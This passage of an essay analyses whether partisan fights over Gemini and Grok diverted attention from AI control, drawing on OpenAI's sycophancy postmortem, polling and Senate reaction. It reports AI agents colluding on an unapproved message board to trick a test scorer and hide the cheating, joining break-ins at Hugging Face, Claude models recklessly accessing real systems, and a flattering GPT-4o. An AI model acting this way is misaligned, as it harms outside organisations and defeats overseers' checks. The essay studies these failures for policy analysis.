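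Researchers could count such articles with a content analysis, in which several people read a large sample of coverage and sort it by frame under fixed rules. It is harder to estimate how many reporters would have written if Gemini's error had not been political, such as drawing Roman emperors with wristwatches, because those articles don't exist. The next best evidence is what people asked the companies to do, and what happened after failures that had little to do with party politics.

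### The remedies people wanted and the ones they got

Gemini's loudest critics wanted different values. Ben Thompson wanted Google to replace people, including Sundar Pichai, and Senator Lummis wanted a commitment to put accuracy before ideology. Margaret Mitchell wanted better planning for foreseeable uses. Eastern Mirror (2024) reported that a technology minister in India was concerned that Gemini might have violated the country's IT laws.

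Articles that treated the misbehavior as a problem of control were easy to find, even outside specialist circles. *Gemini's fiasco proves AI is moving too fast for Google*, a column on the phone site Android Central, blamed the fiasco on "over-tuning" for diversity and pointed out that controversy doesn't help a company make money.

Google mostly chose the engineering remedies, such as better tests, and Pichai kept his job. The company also seems to have worked on Gemini's values, judging by the chatbot's balanced answers in The Washington Post's 2026 test. So the demand for different values didn't stop Google from working on its tests, and it may have improved Gemini's answers.

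After Grok's replies, many critics blamed its owner, Elon Musk, but no one could expect the owner to change. Renée DiResta and the AI Futures Project instead asked for the prompts to be published. xAI agreed, and it promised stricter review and constant monitoring. These measures also suit a company that has lost control of its product, but none of them limits what Musk can order openly.

A company accused of having a political agenda has a strong motive to describe the problem as a failure of control, because "we made a mistake" is a better defense than "we meant it". Its choice of remedies therefore reveals little about how much the public cared about control. Public attention matters more afterward, when somebody has to check whether the company kept its promises. A blogger and a nonprofit checked xAI's published prompts and found the lapses, while the federal government's most visible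 response to Gemini was a set of contract rules about truth and neutrality. If the argument about bias drew attention away from control, it probably did so in the questions that officials chose to ask.

### A failure with little party politics

About three weeks before Grok's replies about South Africa, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The update is a useful comparison because neither political party had much reason to defend or attack flattery.

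A week after it finished releasing the update, OpenAI published an account of what its testing had missed. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered people using the model to do harm. None of the tests before release tracked flattery, although the company's public guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work wasn't part of the release process. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but hadn't told its expert testers to look for it. Some of them still felt that something was off. OpenAI overruled them, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

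In line with its diagnosis, OpenAI said it would test for flattery before each release, treat behavior problems as something that could block a launch even when the numbers looked good, and add an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback. It also admitted it had said too little about the update, which it had expected to be subtle, and promised to announce even small changes.

Google never published anything comparable about Gemini. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the image feature returned, but he didn't describe the testing done before launch. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process, but gave no further explanation.

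OpenAI had first published a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which the software developer Simon Willison called "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was delighted with the longer one and compared it to the report that engineers write after a service goes down. Criticism from users and technical people was apparently enough to prompt the longer explanation, without pressure from a senator.

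This is some evidence that the argument about bias drew attention away from control, since the less political failure led to the better explanation. But the comparison involves different companies as well as different failures. OpenAI also published part of its guidelines for reviewers after the political complaints about the Trump poem, and it traced the source of its goblins in detail when hardly anyone was angry. It seems fairly willing to explain itself whatever the subject. A better test would be how Google or xAI explained a nonpolitical failure.

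Official attention also went to the failure that posed less risk to users. Gemini's pictures were embarrassing but injured nobody, yet the president signed an order that cites them. No president has signed an order about flattery, although about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company acknowledged that a flattering model could endanger people's mental health.

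### Break-ins during security tests

The failures of 2026 were far more serious. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. These agents are programs in which a language model carries out long tasks with little supervision. Two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat on the test. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

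Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that the board had carried more than 70,000 messages and files. He called the attack an offshoot of a more ambitious effort, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). He also said the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so they seem to have been hiding it mostly from the scorer.

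This failure went on much longer than Gemini's or Grok's. METR and Redwood investigated one week in July, but the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that week, and OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May. Thousands of strangers were watching Gemini and Grok and posted what they saw. The public can't see a company's internal tests, so the ability to stop a system is less useful there.

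Anthropic also had trouble noticing what its models had done. Between July and September it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had got into other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the access was real. One incident happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incidents as serious.

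Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic (2026) withdrew this judgment after closer study, concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. But it found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. People who accepted Grok's explanation of its own instructions made much the same mistake.

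Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. The company had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules. In a simulated version built afterward, the model from the worst incident was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models were willing to about 30 percent of the time, though Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behavior.

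Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude all passed tests that didn't include the situation in which they failed: a request for a picture of a Viking, a user who wanted praise, and an exercise that turned out to be real. An effective warning in 2024 would have exposed this weakness, and a public argument about Google's testing might have made other developers look harder for gaps in their own. The connection is limited, though. Someone who had studied the Gemini affair closely would have learned to distrust clean test results, but not how to keep 1,200 agents off a message board.

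### How Washington reacted

Officials readily saw the break-ins as a problem of control. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI on September 10. That day the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported that a Democrat and a Republican in the House had already drafted security standards for agents.

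At Hawley's hearing on September 30, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots." The senators then argued about liability and China. Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for damage caused by reckless design. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Other Republicans mostly stressed that America must not fall behind China, although one, Ashley Moody, also asked about incident reporting. Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards.

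The senators did not divide perfectly along party lines. Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared the concern about China and said policymakers were stuck "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy.

One witness, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, said that criminal laws against hacking often require proof of intent, and that this standard is hard to apply when an AI agent does the hacking. The ban on "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments raises a similar problem. Ohm recommended strict liability, under which a company pays for certain kinds of damage whether or not it intended or expected the damage. Such a rule would remove the need to establish a motive, a question that took up much of the argument about Gemini.

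The White House preferred voluntary measures. On September 29, the day before the hearing, AI executives signed a safety accord that sets out "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt. Trump called it "morally binding." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them.

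Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The new name does not make an agent easier to stop, but Trump's stated reason for resisting a slowdown was competition with China, not bias.

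One private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California on September 29. It asked for a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems, rather than for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

After the break-ins, politicians disagreed about how much to regulate AI, as they do about most industries. If two and a half years of argument about "woke AI" had led them to see every AI failure as a question of values, we would expect them to have treated the break-ins that way too. Their response is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the diversion claim. A weaker version, that the argument about bias took some time away from the question of control before 2026, could still be true.

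### Whether concern about AI differs by party

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2021 and 2023, they were about 15 points more likely to say that AI made them more concerned than excited (Tech Brew, 2025). The gap had closed by June 2025 (Pew Research Center, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). In September 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried, both in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and in an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

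| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Labow for AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

The pollsters asked different questions, so the rows don't form a trend, but the change since 2023 looks real. That change is roughly what one would expect if Republicans had heard for years that AI safety was "woke" and had stopped worrying about AI's dangers.

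In 2024, Democrats and Republicans had about the same opinion of AI companies, according to an Axios Harris poll described by The Washington Times (2026). Since then, Democrats' opinion has fallen sharply and Republicans' has improved. If complaints about biased chatbots were shaping Republicans' views, their opinion of the companies that make those chatbots should have worsened. The shift coincided with a new Republican administration that promotes AI, and partisan reactions to the president's support for AI would better explain the change in both parties.

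The public seems to have kept control in mind, and the parties still agree on a good deal about AI. A majority of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and the share was similar in both parties. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

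Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. Three polls in September asked which party would handle it better, and their results differed. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42 percent to 29. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent chose Democrats, 21 percent Republicans and 39 percent neither. The wording probably explains some of the difference. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which may have led some who trust neither party to name one.

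### Other reasons for the lack of attention

There are simpler reasons why few people drew a lesson about control from Gemini and Grok, most obviously that the failures did little harm. A picture of an Asian Founding Father harms nobody, while Hugging Face had intruders in its systems. Congress started to investigate after an outside company had been attacked, as one would expect if officials respond to damage. But the most harmful of these failures was also the least partisan and the most recent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of harm from the effect of politics.

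Quick fixes probably mattered too. A story about a technical fault tends to end when the company repairs it, and xAI did that within a day, whereas investigators were still working on the break-ins months later. Gemini fits this explanation less well. Its pictures of people were unavailable for half a year, and political interest kept the story going long after a technical one would have ended, as the argument moved on to Gemini's written answers and then into an executive order.

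Ridicule had a mixed effect on attention to control. When Sam Altman imitated Grok by bringing up South Africa in the middle of a sentence, the joke worked only because readers understood that the chatbot was malfunctioning. Jokes therefore spread the view that the problem was one of control, perhaps further than any technical article did. But few people who laugh at a chatbot's remarks about a puppy go on to ask who approves changes to its prompt.

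People may also have grown used to chatbots being wrong. Companies encourage this, and Raghavan reminded readers that Gemini "will make mistakes." But there is little sign that the public has relaxed about AI in general. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The rise came before the Gemini episode, and the figures did not visibly change after either episode. However, Pew asks about AI in daily life, and someone can worry about that and still take little interest in another chatbot error.

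Lack of harm seems the strongest of these explanations. It accounts for why officials took only mild interest in Gemini's testing and Grok's access controls, and why they suddenly took an interest in OpenAI's agents. The argument about bias may also have drawn attention away, but the evidence can be explained without it.

### Two objections

Neither company had a serious loss of control. Google and xAI both noticed a fault in a consumer product and stopped it. But a limited failure can still be a warning that deserves attention, and OpenAI's flattering update shows how much a company can learn from one that lasts only a few days. Google may have learned just as much in private, but if so, other developers could not benefit from it. xAI lost control of changes to Grok's prompt twice in three months, which is worth investigating at any company whose models may later do more than answer questions.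 The public lost a chance to ask about tests and approvals while the mistakes still did little harm.

The other objection, which has some merit, is that political anger brought out information that a technical story would not have. xAI published Grok's prompts after an uproar over propaganda, and the federal contract rules allow agencies to request system prompts and the results of bias tests. It's hard to imagine an executive order requiring such disclosures because of a nonpolitical fault.

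But anger about a chatbot's values mostly leads developers to disclose information about those values. A published prompt or a promise of neutrality helps people find out what a developer told its model to do. To judge control, they also need to know how the developer checks the model's behavior and how the developer responds when those checks fail. After the break-ins, The Decoder reported, METR called for independent investigations into which safeguards were active, whether particular training had reinforced the behavior, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause, among other questions. Google and xAI have answered hardly any of the equivalent questions about Gemini's pictures and Grok's replies. OpenAI answered several of them about flattery, under much less political pressure.

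Technical disclosure is also limited by what the company is willing to show. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of its agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, and Greenblatt called this an excellent precedent. But the agreement covered only the agents' behavior, so outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI's own report for the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned remedies.
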